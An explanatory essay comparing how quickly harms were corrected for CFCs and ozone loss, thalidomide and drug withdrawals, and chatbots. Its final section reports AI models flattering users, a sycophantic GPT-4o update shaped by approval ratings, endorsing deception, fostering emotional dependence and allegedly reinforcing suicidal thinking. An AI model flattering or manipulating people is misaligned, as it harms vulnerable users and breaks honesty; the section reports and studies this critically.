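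## CFCs and the ozone layer: thirteen years from hypothesis to treaty

Governments agreed to restrict CFCs before scientists had established how much damage the gases were doing. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Nobody had yet observed any such loss. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production and use of CFCs. By November 2026, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

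### A prediction from chemistry

Molina and Rowland wanted to know where CFCs ended up. The gases are so stable that nothing near the ground breaks them down. They hardly dissolve in rain, and the ultraviolet light that can split them does not reach the lower atmosphere. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break off chlorine atoms.

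Each chlorine atom then attacks ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms that absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Two reactions do the damage:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone. In the second, it gives that atom to a single oxygen atom, which leaves the chlorine free to react with more ozone. According to a Columbia University lecture, each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules.

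The 1974 paper also gave a reason not to wait for visible damage. Even if emissions stopped growing, the amount of CFCs in the air would rise to between 10 and 30 times its level at the time. Because the gases take years to drift upwards, any ozone loss would probably keep getting worse for some time after scientists first measured it.

People used CFCs for over forty years before anyone worked out what happened to them in the air. Thomas Midgley, who had put lead in petrol, developed them in 1928 as a safe replacement for toxic and flammable refrigerants. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* dates their launch as Freon to 1931 and reports that annual sales of CFC spray cans had reached 2.3 billion by 1968.

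The British scientist James Lovelock had measured CFCs over the Atlantic with a very sensitive detector he had invented in the 1950s. He saw the chemicals mainly as a way to trace air movements, and Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* quotes his 1973 statement that they posed "no conceivable hazard". His measurements were vital to Molina and Rowland because they showed that the air held roughly as much CFC as industry had ever made, so hardly any was breaking down.

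Slower growth would have helped in this case. American production of fluorocarbons, the group that includes CFCs, grew by 8.7% a year in the 1960s, a rate that doubles output about every eight years. The discovery depended on a good detector and laboratory chemistry, and both would probably have worked with less CFC in the air. The warning could have come at about the same time, with less chlorine already on its way to the stratosphere.

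### The aerosol ban and the stall

The first restrictions came quickly. About half the CFCs used in the United States went into spray cans, and many shoppers stopped buying the cans soon after the warning. Manufacturers could switch to pumps, roll-on deodorants or hydrocarbon propellants, which were flammable but cheaper. In 1976 the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, supported the theory. In March 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in nearly all sprays.

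The EPA issued its part of the ban under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the law under which its asbestos ban later failed. With CFCs, the agency was banning something that many companies had already replaced.

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, disputed the theory. But it told Congress in 1974, and newspaper readers in 1975, that it would stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. Kehoe had made much the same promise about leaded petrol fifty years earlier.

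Progress then stalled. Refrigeration, air conditioning, insulating foam and the cleaning of electronic circuits all needed CFCs, and these uses kept growing. In October 1980 the EPA said it was considering a limit on CFCs, but the Reagan administration, which took office three months later, did not pursue it. World production had dipped after 1974 but was rising again by the mid-1980s.

The science also seemed less alarming. In 1979 the National Academy estimated the eventual loss of ozone at about 16%, but it lowered the estimate to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984 as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. The lower estimates weakened the case for regulation just as substitutes needed investment. DuPont had identified some possible substitutes, but it cut back its research around 1980 because they would cost much more than CFCs and customers had no reason to pay more.

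In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs.

### The hole over Antarctica

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that average October ozone over their Halley station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200 in 1984. If compressed at ground level, 100 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick (NOAA, 2026).

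The survey had been measuring ozone at Halley since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs. Without that record, the low readings would have been much harder to interpret. A NASA satellite was measuring ozone over the same region, but its software had flagged the lowest values as probable errors.

No model had predicted such a large loss. Molina and Rowland had calculated only reactions between gases, and had warned that almost nothing was known about how chlorine behaved on particles in the stratosphere. Reactions on particles turned out to cause the hole. In the polar winter, reactions on ice particles in clouds convert harmless chlorine compounds into reactive ones, which destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

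When the Montreal negotiations ended, some scientists still disputed this explanation and blamed winds or solar activity instead. On 16 September 1987, the day countries signed the treaty, a NASA aircraft flying from southern Chile recorded chlorine monoxide rising sharply exactly where ozone fell. NASA announced its first results two weeks later, and in March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were the main cause.

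The American chief negotiator, Richard Benedick, later wrote that the ozone hole had played little part in the talks because nobody could yet explain it. That may be true of the formal arguments, but the discovery probably still added urgency.

### A weak treaty that could be tightened

The original Protocol was too weak to protect the ozone layer. It froze CFC use in rich countries at the 1986 level from mid-1989 and required them to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Even with those cuts, chlorine would have kept building up.

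But the treaty also required governments to review its limits regularly in light of new science, and it let them tighten the limits on listed chemicals without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), continuous ozone monitoring plays a key role in evaluating the treaty and supporting its revisions. In 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment, which extended the treaty to HFCs, substitutes that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate.

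Counting to 1989, when the first international limits took effect, the correction lag was about fifteen years.

### Why DuPont changed its mind

DuPont supported international limits in 1986 but still opposed a rapid phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after the international panel had reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

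A cynical explanation is that DuPont wanted a market for its substitutes. The substitutes were expensive and would sell only if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market, and a large chemical company was well placed to make them. This is partly true, but DuPont had no finished substitutes for most uses in 1986, and restrictions were a real risk for it.

Fear of American regulation explains the 1986 change better. In 1977 Congress had told the EPA to control any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to damage the stratosphere and endanger health. This standard did not require proof of harm, and it was close to the one the court had accepted in the leaded petrol case a year earlier. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA for failing to use this power and obtained a court-approved timetable for a decision in 1987. American producers therefore faced limits at home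 while their European rivals faced much weaker ones, and a treaty would at least bind both.

DuPont's later decision to stop production fits the scientific explanation better, because neither the law nor the market changed much in those three weeks. It also helped that CFCs accounted for only about 2% of the company's sales.

### Producers, substitutes and poorer countries

CFCs were easier to control because few companies made them. Five produced the entire American supply, so the EPA could limit output at a handful of plants instead of inspecting every refrigerator and foam factory.

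Substitutes mattered too, but many were not ready in 1987. Electronics companies had considered CFC solvents almost indispensable for cleaning circuit boards. Once they knew the supply would end, engineers found that they could clean many boards with water, or change the soldering so that boards needed no cleaning. Except in the case of spray cans, the treaty gave companies much more reason to look for substitutes than a decade of warnings without a deadline had.

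A country could still have stayed outside the treaty and sold cheap CFCs to everyone else. To prevent this, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later some products that contained them. The threat of lost trade made staying out less attractive, but China and India, which had large home markets, still held back from joining. They had done little to cause the problem and did not want to pay more for refrigerators.

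In 1990 governments created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. It started with $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*, the fund works through the World Bank, three UN agencies and individual governments. Every country has since ratified the Protocol.

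We cannot tell from one treaty how much each of these measures contributed, but the stall of the early 1980s shows that a credible theory and good measurements were not enough without a strong reason to act.

### The illegal CFC-11

A later episode tested whether cheating on the treaty could be detected. Manufacturers used CFC-11, one of the two gases Molina and Rowland studied, to make insulating foam. Production was supposed to have ended worldwide by 2010, apart from small exemptions, so the only remaining emissions should have been slow leaks from old foam and equipment.

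Scientists can check this by measuring CFC-11 in the air. They know roughly how fast it breaks down, so they can calculate from its concentration how much is still escaping. The concentration fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that yearly emissions had risen about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, above the 2002–2012 average. Leaks could not easily explain the rise, which suggested new production, probably in eastern Asia.

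Within two months, journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In May 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol confirmed that eastern China was the main source. Concentrations measured in South Korea and Japan rose when air arrived from there. The team calculated that the region had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40–60% of the global increase. Other regions had too few monitoring stations to locate the rest.

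The Chinese government inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes to roughly 52,000, close to their level before the rise. Axios' *UN report* (2023) says a UN-backed panel found that the decline had put the ozone layer back on course to recover.

Scientists took more than five years to detect and report the new emissions, but the emissions fell substantially within about a year of publication. By then production was already illegal, substitutes were on sale and China had agreed to the rules. The scientists still had to rule out natural changes in air movement, and they had no global monitoring network dense enough to find the source at once.

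That network has since weakened in places. The WMO has warned that the number of ground stations tracking ozone is falling, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat reports that governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 discussed new stations to monitor controlled gases, particularly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them.

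The same meeting gave the Multilateral Fund only $695 million for 2027–2029, almost half of it carried over from earlier years. Technical advisers had estimated that the fund needed $1.23–1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

### Recovery takes decades

Ending production does not remove the chlorine already in the air. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the last full UN-backed assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic date is nearly eighty years after the treaty. The Executive Summary of the next assessment is available, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

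Recovery is also uneven from year to year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which trapped the cold air that helps chlorine destroy ozone. The hole could have been roughly 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

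Part of the remaining problem comes from a treaty exemption that still lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products. Negotiators allowed this because they assumed that very little would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put that assumed loss at 0.5% of production. Actual emissions have been higher. Together with space debris, they could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, into the 2070s, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

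## Thalidomide and drug withdrawals: fast correction and its limits

Unlike ozone loss, the harm from thalidomide, a sedative that injured unborn children, ended soon after sales did. Its West German maker, Chemie Grünenthal, stopped selling it in November 1961. West Germany recorded more than 900 new victims in 1962, when women who had taken the pills before the withdrawal were still giving birth, but only 14 in the next five years, according to Ruthenberg's *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (2016).

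By then the drug had injured about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Many were born with shortened or missing arms and legs, and many died young. An unknown number died before birth.

### A sleeping pill that seemed harmless

Grünenthal launched thalidomide as Contergan in autumn 1957. West Germans could buy it without a prescription, and the drug eventually reached 46 countries, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*.

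Grünenthal called thalidomide completely harmless largely because its chemists could not kill mice with it. Oral doses of more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight killed none, while 300 milligrams per kilogram of a common barbiturate killed half the animals. But thalidomide barely dissolves in water, and *The History of Thalidomide* explains that the mice survived because they absorbed so little of it. Grünenthal never measured how much reached their blood. George Somers, a pharmacologist at the British distributor Distillers, suggested in print that poor absorption might explain the result, and later found that a finely ground version in sugar solution was highly toxic to mice.

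Nobody tested thalidomide on pregnant animals before it was sold to people. Such a test was feasible, because the developer of another sedative, meprobamate, had already given his drug to breeding rats and examined their young.

### Two years of nerve damage

In October 1959 a neurologist named Voss asked Grünenthal whether Contergan could have damaged the nerves of three patients who had taken it for a year. The company answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice", although its representatives had been hearing about cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness since April. Another neurologist, Frenkel, wrote a paper on 20 patients and refused when the company's representatives pressed him to withdraw or delay it, but the paper did not appear until May 1961. By the end of that month there were at least 1,300 known cases, and Grünenthal took steps to make the drug available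 only on prescription.

Nerve damage did not readily prompt a withdrawal because it came on gradually, usually after months of use, and tingling feet have many other causes. West Germany also had no effective drug law or regulator, which left the decision to a company that was earning more than a million marks a month from Contergan in the winter of 1960, almost half its turnover. In April 1960 the company's head of research, Heinrich Mückter, wrote in an internal document that "everything must be done to avoid prescription enforcement". Ruthenberg quotes him as explaining that much of the turnover came from over-the-counter sales.

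Requiring a prescription might have been a reasonable response if nerve damage had been the only harm, but it did little to protect pregnant women, because doctors were giving them the drug for morning sickness.

### Tracing the birth defects

William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, delivered three babies with similar limb defects between 4 May and 8 June 1961. He had never seen such a case at his hospital, which had 4,000 births a year. He checked the mothers' notes and found that thalidomide was the only drug they had all received. On 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. He also told Distillers' Australian representatives, but their report did not reach the company's London office until 21 November.

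In West Germany, the paediatrician Hans Weicker nearly found the cause in August. Five of the 20 mothers he had asked mentioned Contergan, but he dismissed the link because he had heard, wrongly, that Americans were taking thalidomide widely without a similar epidemic. Another paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, went door to door to question families. When Lenz told him of his suspicions in November, Weicker rechecked his records and found 34 mothers who had taken the drug.

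Lenz telephoned Grünenthal on 15 November and then sent a registered letter. The newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published his suspicions on 26 November, and Contergan was off the West German market the next day. The correction lag for the birth defects was between five and six months, counted from McBride's warning in June.

Several things made attribution quick. The defects were conspicuous and normally extremely rare. A Munich gynaecologist who saw one case in 1959 found nothing like it in the records of a Bavarian institution for disabled children going back to 1913. The latency was less than nine months, compared with decades for asbestos. The drug caused the defects between about the 35th and 50th days of pregnancy, so investigators could ask each mother what she had taken in those weeks. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that 0.17% of Hamburg's newborns,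 or about one in 600, had the new defects, while other malformations had not become more common, which made it hard to attribute the increase to better record-keeping. Rapid sales probably helped too, because McBride saw three cases in five weeks rather than one a year.

Some experts still had doubts after the withdrawal. In April 1962 Josef Warkany, a leading authority on birth defects, pointed out that some mothers had taken thalidomide and had healthy children, while others had affected children and said they had never taken it. Researchers later worked out that the first group had taken it after the dangerous weeks of pregnancy. Some of the second group had taken it unknowingly, in products that did not name it. Warkany considered the end of the epidemic the real proof, but that proof could come only after Grünenthal stopped selling the drug.

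The correction was slower in Sweden and Canada. Reports of the German withdrawal used only the German brand name, so Swedish doctors and patients did not realise they had the same drug under other names. Canada licensed thalidomide only in April 1961, but the drug stayed on sale there until March 1962, more than three months after the German withdrawal. *The revival of thalidomide* (2011) reports about 115 Canadian cases.

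### Frances Kelsey's refusal

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States. The William S. Merrell company applied to the FDA in September 1960, and the FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency the month before. In her recollections, published by the FDA, she says her supervisors gave it to her because she was new and a sleeping pill looked easy to review.

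American law already required a company to show that a drug was safe before selling it, but the FDA had only sixty days to object. If it did not, the drug was approved automatically. Reviewers could prevent this by telling the company that its application was incomplete and listing the gaps. The company then had to supply more evidence, and the sixty days began again.

Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found problems with Merrell's application. Many of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. In early 1961, Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* by Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, describing nerve damage in four patients. Merrell had not mentioned this effect in its application. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could harm an adult's nerves, nine months of it might harm a fetus, and she asked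 for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more studies. The company pressed Frances Kelsey to decide because Christmas was the best season for selling sedatives. But according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she said "the responsibility for releasing a drug is ours, not theirs". On 30 November 1961 Merrell told her that the drug had been withdrawn in West Germany. She had not predicted missing limbs, and the news surprised her.

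This is the strongest case for delay in the comparison. Merrell had to supply evidence that thalidomide was safe before it could sell the drug, so Kelsey did not have to prove that it was dangerous. Merrell lost sales every month that doubts remained, which gave it a reason to answer her questions, while Grünenthal kept earning money from the drug in West Germany. Under the Kehoe rule, which was applied to leaded petrol, sales would have continued until somebody proved harm.

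But the FDA would have learned much less in the fourteen months between the application and the news of birth defects if every country had waited. The decisive evidence came from children born in Europe and Australia to mothers who had taken the drug. Without that evidence, Kelsey might eventually have approved it with a warning against use in pregnancy, which Merrell had offered to print. That warning would not have protected women who took the drug before they knew they were pregnant.

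Laboratory tests might have provided the evidence instead. Somers began testing pregnant rabbits in November 1961 and published pictures of the same kind of limb damage within five months. But the result depended on the choice of animal and method, because rats given thalidomide more often lost their litters, and several early experiments found no effect.

### The pills that got through

The ban on sales did not cover drugs a company called experimental. Merrell gave thalidomide to more than 1,200 American doctors, and its salesmen told many of them that approval was near and that they did not need to keep careful records. Some patients did not know the drug was unapproved. In December 1961 the company wrote to 37 of the doctors, the only ones it had named to the FDA, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. The FDA did not obtain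 the full list of doctors until April 1962.

Kelsey recalled 17 affected children in the United States but did not think the count was complete. About half of the mothers had obtained the drug abroad. Ray Nulsen in Cincinnati, one of Merrell's investigators, had delivered several affected babies. Weicker had written to American hospitals asking about such cases, and only Cincinnati reported any. He discounted them because he thought the drug was on sale throughout the country. A properly recorded trial in Cincinnati might have exposed the danger before Weicker or Lenz did.

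### The 1962 law and the reporting systems

Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug prices and trying to pass a reform bill. His allies gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page on 15 July 1962. Opposition to the bill soon collapsed. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously that autumn in response to the disaster, although Americans had largely escaped it.

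The amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they replaced automatic approval with an explicit decision by the FDA. Patients in trials generally had to give consent. Rules issued in 1963 required companies to submit their animal data and trial plans before testing a drug on people, name the doctors involved and report alarming side effects immediately. These rules closed the loophole that had allowed Merrell to distribute its pills.

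Trials cannot find every danger, because a side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear among a few thousand volunteers. So governments also set up systems for collecting reports about drugs already on sale. Britain created a Committee on Safety of Drugs and in 1964 began sending doctors yellow cards for reporting suspected reactions. The World Health Organization started pooling reports from ten countries in 1968. If a similar system had existed in 1960, an independent office might have connected the nerve cases that Voss, Frenkel and Florence saw separately. At the time, the fullest collection of such cases was in Grünenthal's files.

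These systems compare reports about one drug with reports about all others. If 5% of the reports about a drug mention liver damage, but only 1% of the reports about all other drugs do, that is a reason to investigate. It doesn't prove that the drug causes liver damage, since publicity or the patients' illness could also explain the difference. Doctors also don't report most reactions, and nobody may know how many people took the drug.

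### What happened with 462 other drugs

Thalidomide's sudden withdrawal was unusual. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched medical databases, reference books and regulators' records for medicines that at least one country withdrew between 1950 and 2014 because of suspected side effects. They excluded herbal and non-prescription products and drugs that companies dropped for purely commercial reasons. For each drug, they found the year of launch, the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country.

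The median time from the first report of side effects to the first withdrawal was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs it was 15 years or more. Deaths were among the reasons for withdrawal in 114 cases. For drugs launched after 1960 the median was three years, but it did not fall consistently within that group. Detection improved, with a median time from launch to first report of four years for drugs launched after 1960, compared with eight for all the drugs. Drugs whose side effects were reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any sooner after that first report.

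Even the improvement in these medians is partly an artefact of when the sample ends. A drug launched in 2000 could enter the sample only if some country withdrew it within about fourteen years, so slow corrections of recent drugs are missing. But Onakpoya and colleagues note that from 1985 onwards more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample. The record since thalidomide is probably better than before, but it has not improved steadily.

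A six-year wait was not always a mistake. For 71% of the drugs, the best evidence before withdrawal was case reports, which can mislead. A regulator that banned every drug after one worrying report would remove many good ones. But the sample omits harmful drugs that no country withdrew.

Only 43 of the 462 drugs, or 9%, were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. The researchers could not establish where each drug had approval, so some of those 179 may never have been on sale anywhere else. Withdrawals were much rarer in African countries, many of which lacked the staff and systems to monitor drugs. A later study, *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, shows that some governments' lists of essential medicines still included drugs that other countries had withdrawn as unsafe.

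### Patients who wait for good drugs

Requiring evidence before sale also delays drugs that turn out to be safe and useful. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 amendments. He argued that patients had lost more by waiting for good drugs, or never getting them, than they had gained by avoiding bad ones. A regulator may be slow to notice this harm because it is less likely to be reported than a child's injury from an approved drug, since the family of someone who died waiting may never learn that a treatment existed.

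The fall had begun before 1962 and also occurred in other countries, so the amendments cannot explain all of it. Not every missing drug was a loss, since the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved under the old law and found roughly 1,000 of them ineffective. But Peltzman's point is serious for a fatal disease with no good treatment. AIDS activists made it forcefully in the 1980s, and in 1992 the FDA began approving some drugs for serious illnesses on early signs of benefit if companies continued their trials.

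Merrell made its own version of the argument in 1961, saying that keeping thalidomide off the market might lead to more deaths because people often died from overdoses of barbiturates, while an overdose of thalidomide was rarely fatal. Kelsey saw "a grain of truth" in this but did not think it outweighed what nobody yet knew about the drug. Her judgement was sound even without hindsight, because other sleeping pills were already available and Merrell could have done the missing studies.

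Her refusal also left the FDA free to approve the drug later, when there was evidence of a benefit worth the risk. The FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, and in 2006 for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests and use contraception.

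## Chatbots and vulnerable users: one fault fixed in days, others not for years

A chatbot runs on its maker's computers, so the company can change it for every user at once, whereas a withdrawn drug has to be collected from pharmacies and homes. In April 2025 OpenAI started releasing a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, and began withdrawing it four days later. Companies have been much slower to deal with the harm that chatbots may do to distressed users, some of them children, over weeks or months of conversation. Families and states were still suing over this in December 2026, more than two years after the first American lawsuit over the death of such a user.

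### The flattering update

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring these with several reward signals, and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new signal and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The updated model showed what researchers call sycophancy: it praised users too much, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

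The results of OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. The company also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI tried the update on a few people first, which slowed the release but gave false reassurance. The trial measured whether people liked the model, and pursuing people's approval had probably helped cause the fault. A longer trial with the same measure might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

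The release started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Over the weekend users posted absurd examples of the model's praise, and on Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". That night the company changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

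OpenAI could easily reverse the update because it controlled every copy of the model and still had the earlier version. It also did not have to prove that the update had injured anyone, because the flattery was itself the fault and a screenshot was enough to show it. The fast release helped people notice the problem quickly, but it also exposed a very large number of people to it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at the time at 500 million people a week.

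### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o still flattered users after the rollback, which removed only the flattery that the update had added. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o had given sycophantic answers to 14.5% of the prompts in a test meant to provoke them, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5. In real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

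OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 arrived. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. People had used the April update for a weekend, but they had been talking to GPT-4o for more than a year. Their attachment to the model was a kind of lock-in and also one of the harms that worried the model's critics.

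### The lawsuits and the safeguards

An early warning came in March 2023, when a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on an app called Chai. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a breakdown closely tied to Setzer's romantic and sexual relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Setzer's mother sued the company in October 2024. Several states then began investigating the company, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

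In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If that figure is right, the systems detected the danger but the company took no effective action. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, which acknowledges that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer.

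More safeguards arrived within months. In early September, OpenAI set out plans for the next 120 days, including stronger protection for teenagers and a way to add trusted contacts, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It had begun sending some conversations showing acute distress to models that reason for longer before answering. It then added parental controls and started work on software to estimate users' ages. In August 2026, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

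Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that under-18s would lose access to open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. It had already tried milder measures for about a year, including a separate model for teenagers introduced after the earlier lawsuits.

### Better answers in OpenAI's tests

In October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published estimates of how many users showed signs of crisis. The table combines these estimates with test results from the same document, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The tests compared the August version of GPT-5 with an update that the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates to 3 October.

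| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Acceptable answers in hard test cases, before and after the update | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

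(The test results in the top row cover a wider range of mental health problems than psychosis and mania.)

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so 0.15% meant about 1.2 million people. This does not show that ChatGPT made them suicidal, because about one in twenty American adults has serious thoughts of suicide in a year, and any service this large will have some of them among its users. The estimates are also uncertain, because software that searches for rare conversations flags many harmless ones and misses some dangerous ones.

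ChatGPT's answers do seem to have improved. OpenAI estimated that undesired answers had fallen by 65–80% in actual use, and clinicians outside the company also preferred the new model, though any two of them agreed on an answer only 71–77% of the time. But OpenAI itself defined what counted as a good answer, and it measured what ChatGPT wrote rather than what happened to the people reading it. Not everyone used the new model, either. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) notes that older, less safe models were still available, although OpenAI was redirecting sensitive conversations away from them.

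### Have flattery and dependence fallen?

Studies of other models are less encouraging. In a 2026 paper in *Science*, Myra Cheng of Stanford University and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when a user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

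In January 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported on a search of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for ones that could distort a user's view of reality or replace the user's own judgement. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for either harm had become more common over the previous year, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the model, its users or what they used it for had changed. Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others.

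Emotional dependence is harder to track. In March 2025 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on 981 people who had used ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Nobody has published a comparable series of measurements covering 2025 and 2026. OpenAI has good evidence that its models flatter less and answer distressed people better, but nobody has good evidence on whether fewer people depend on chatbots.

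### What companies gain from attachment

In ordinary usage figures, a man who talks to a chatbot for five hours a day because he has nobody else looks like a very satisfied customer. His conversations are private, unlike the absurd praise of April 2025, which became public, and he may not want to complain. A company will find him only if it looks for dependence, and it may lose business if it reduces it.

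The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had tested several versions of the April update and chosen one that made users more likely to return each day. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT had told staff in October that the safer model was not connecting with users, and had set a goal of raising daily use by 5% by the end of the year. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 cite the models' flattery and imitation of emotion as evidence that the company was trying to increase use and build dependency.

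OpenAI replies that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information or productive work (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are a reasonable answer to the claim that ChatGPT has captured a generation, but a low average can easily hide the few who use it for hours.

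### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

The families have evidence that most earlier victims of new technologies lacked, because chat records show exactly what the product told someone. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father believes ChatGPT persuaded the boy that a flourishing mind was bound to suffer, and says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Such records can show that a chatbot reinforced a dangerous idea, but not what would have happened without the chatbot, because people often turn to chatbots when they are already in trouble.

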